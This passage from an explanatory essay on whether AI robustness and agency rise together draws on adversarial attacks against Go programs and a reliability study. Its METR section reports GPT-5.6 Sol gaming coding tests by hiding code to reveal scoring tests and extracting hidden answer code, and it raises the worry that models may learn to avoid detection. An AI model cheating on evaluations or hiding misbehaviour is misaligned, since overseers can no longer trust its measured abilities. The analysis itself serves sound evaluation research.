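The win rates aren't directly comparable because the defenders used different amounts of search. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games instead of 81%. The attackers could also practise against a frozen copy of the defender, which is easier for an attacker than facing an opponent that learns.

The defences mostly worked against attacks the programs had trained on and failed against new ones. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as its opponent. Tseng and colleagues mention other work from 2024 in which a network combining both designs was more robust but still vulnerable.

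These programs plan many moves ahead and learned from the results of whole games, so on two of Dung's dimensions they are far more agent-like than an image classifier. Yet they misjudge whether a ring of stones is safe, which an amateur can easily learn to see. More search often helps, so planning can partly make up for poor tracking, but the undefended KataGo shows that even a lot of planning may not be enough.

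### When the agent exploits the test

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

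The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four successes by cheating and three failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four cheating attempts are left out. Based on these tasks alone, its time horizon would be below 16 hours, above 16 hours, or exactly 16 hours, respectively. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is one reason the middle estimate is so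 uncertain.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Partly because of other test results OpenAI shared, it believes the model's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol isn't a clear example of an agent with fragile tracking, because METR didn't test how well it recognises things when conditions change. The fragile detector here is METR's test, in which passing the hidden checks is the cue that the work is good. The model found ways to pass them without doing the work as intended. Over-optimisation of a reward model also exploits a scorer's weakness, but that weakness is found over many rounds of training, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol found weaknesses while working on a task.

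Exploiting a scorer isn't in itself a sign of agency, since natural selection gave cuckoo chicks a way to do it without foresight. Looking for hidden code to use later is better evidence, because the search is useful only for what it makes possible. METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. But METR cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

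### Do robustness and agency rise together?

So far, some AI systems have been robust without being very agentic, and others have been agentic without being very robust. But there is a good argument that training will usually increase both together. If an agent has to recognise something correctly at each of n steps, and its accuracy per step is r, its chance of completing the task is rⁿ. With an accuracy of 99%, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete half of all thousand-step tasks, it would need an accuracy of about 99.93%. Training on long tasks should therefore penalise fragile perception much more than training on single pictures does.

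The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which reduces the pressure for accurate perception. The formula also covers only errors that occur in training. The CoinRun agent could finish long levels without ever being penalised for ignoring the coin. KataGo played a huge number of long games against itself, but its opponent played too much like it to exploit its mistakes with rings. Tseng and colleagues think this is the likely cause of the weakness.

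Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide some direct evidence. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. Their robustness score for each kind of change is

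R = min( accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1 )

Robustness generally rose with model size. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded, and the newest ones improved only modestly. Larger models were often less consistent when repeating the same task. Overall reliability, which combines robustness with consistency and how well the models predict their own success, improved only slightly over two years of releases.

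This supports a correlation between robustness and capability, at least for ordinary disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, which made the Go programs fail. The study also provides little evidence about agency. For each set of tasks, every model had the same type of tools and the same kind of loop for using them, so the models differed mainly in how well they did the tasks. The robustness score is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how often an agent succeeds without disturbances. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 10% to 9%.

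Robustness and agency could be strongly correlated because something else, such as larger networks or broader training, increases both. The different sizes of DINOv2 suggest that these factors can increase robustness without increasing agency. The large network was more than twice as accurate as the small one on the hard photographs, but it was no more of an agent.

Agency in principle requires some robustness, because an agent has to track its surroundings well enough to reach a goal. But that goal needn't be what its designers care about, and tracking something more reliably doesn't give a system goals.

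### Can a robustness score identify an agent?

If robustness and agency are correlated, a high robustness score is evidence that a system is an agent, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose that 20% of the systems an auditor examines are agents, and that 60% of agents and 40% of other systems get a high score. A high score then raises the probability that a system is an agent from 20% to only 27%. If the auditor already knows the system's size and how broad its training was, the score may add nothing.

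A low score also doesn't prove that a system is only a tool. The CoinRun agent would do badly on a test that counted coins. An auditor who saw only that score might think the failure was harmless, but watching the agent would show it dodging every obstacle on the way to the wrong place. Making such an agent better at dodging without correcting its goal would only make it better at reaching the wrong place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the same concern about more advanced systems.

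To find out whether a system is an agent, an auditor would learn more by moving the supposed goal, blocking the usual route to it, and checking whether the system finds another route. Knowing how engineers trained the system and what its outputs can affect would also help. For a frozen image network, the auditor would have to examine the whole system that uses it, because the network produces the same scores in a photo library as in a robot.

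Test scores may also be less trustworthy for capable agents. GPT-5.6 Sol could reason about its test and look for ways around it, whereas an image classifier can't tell that it is being tested. METR writes that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.
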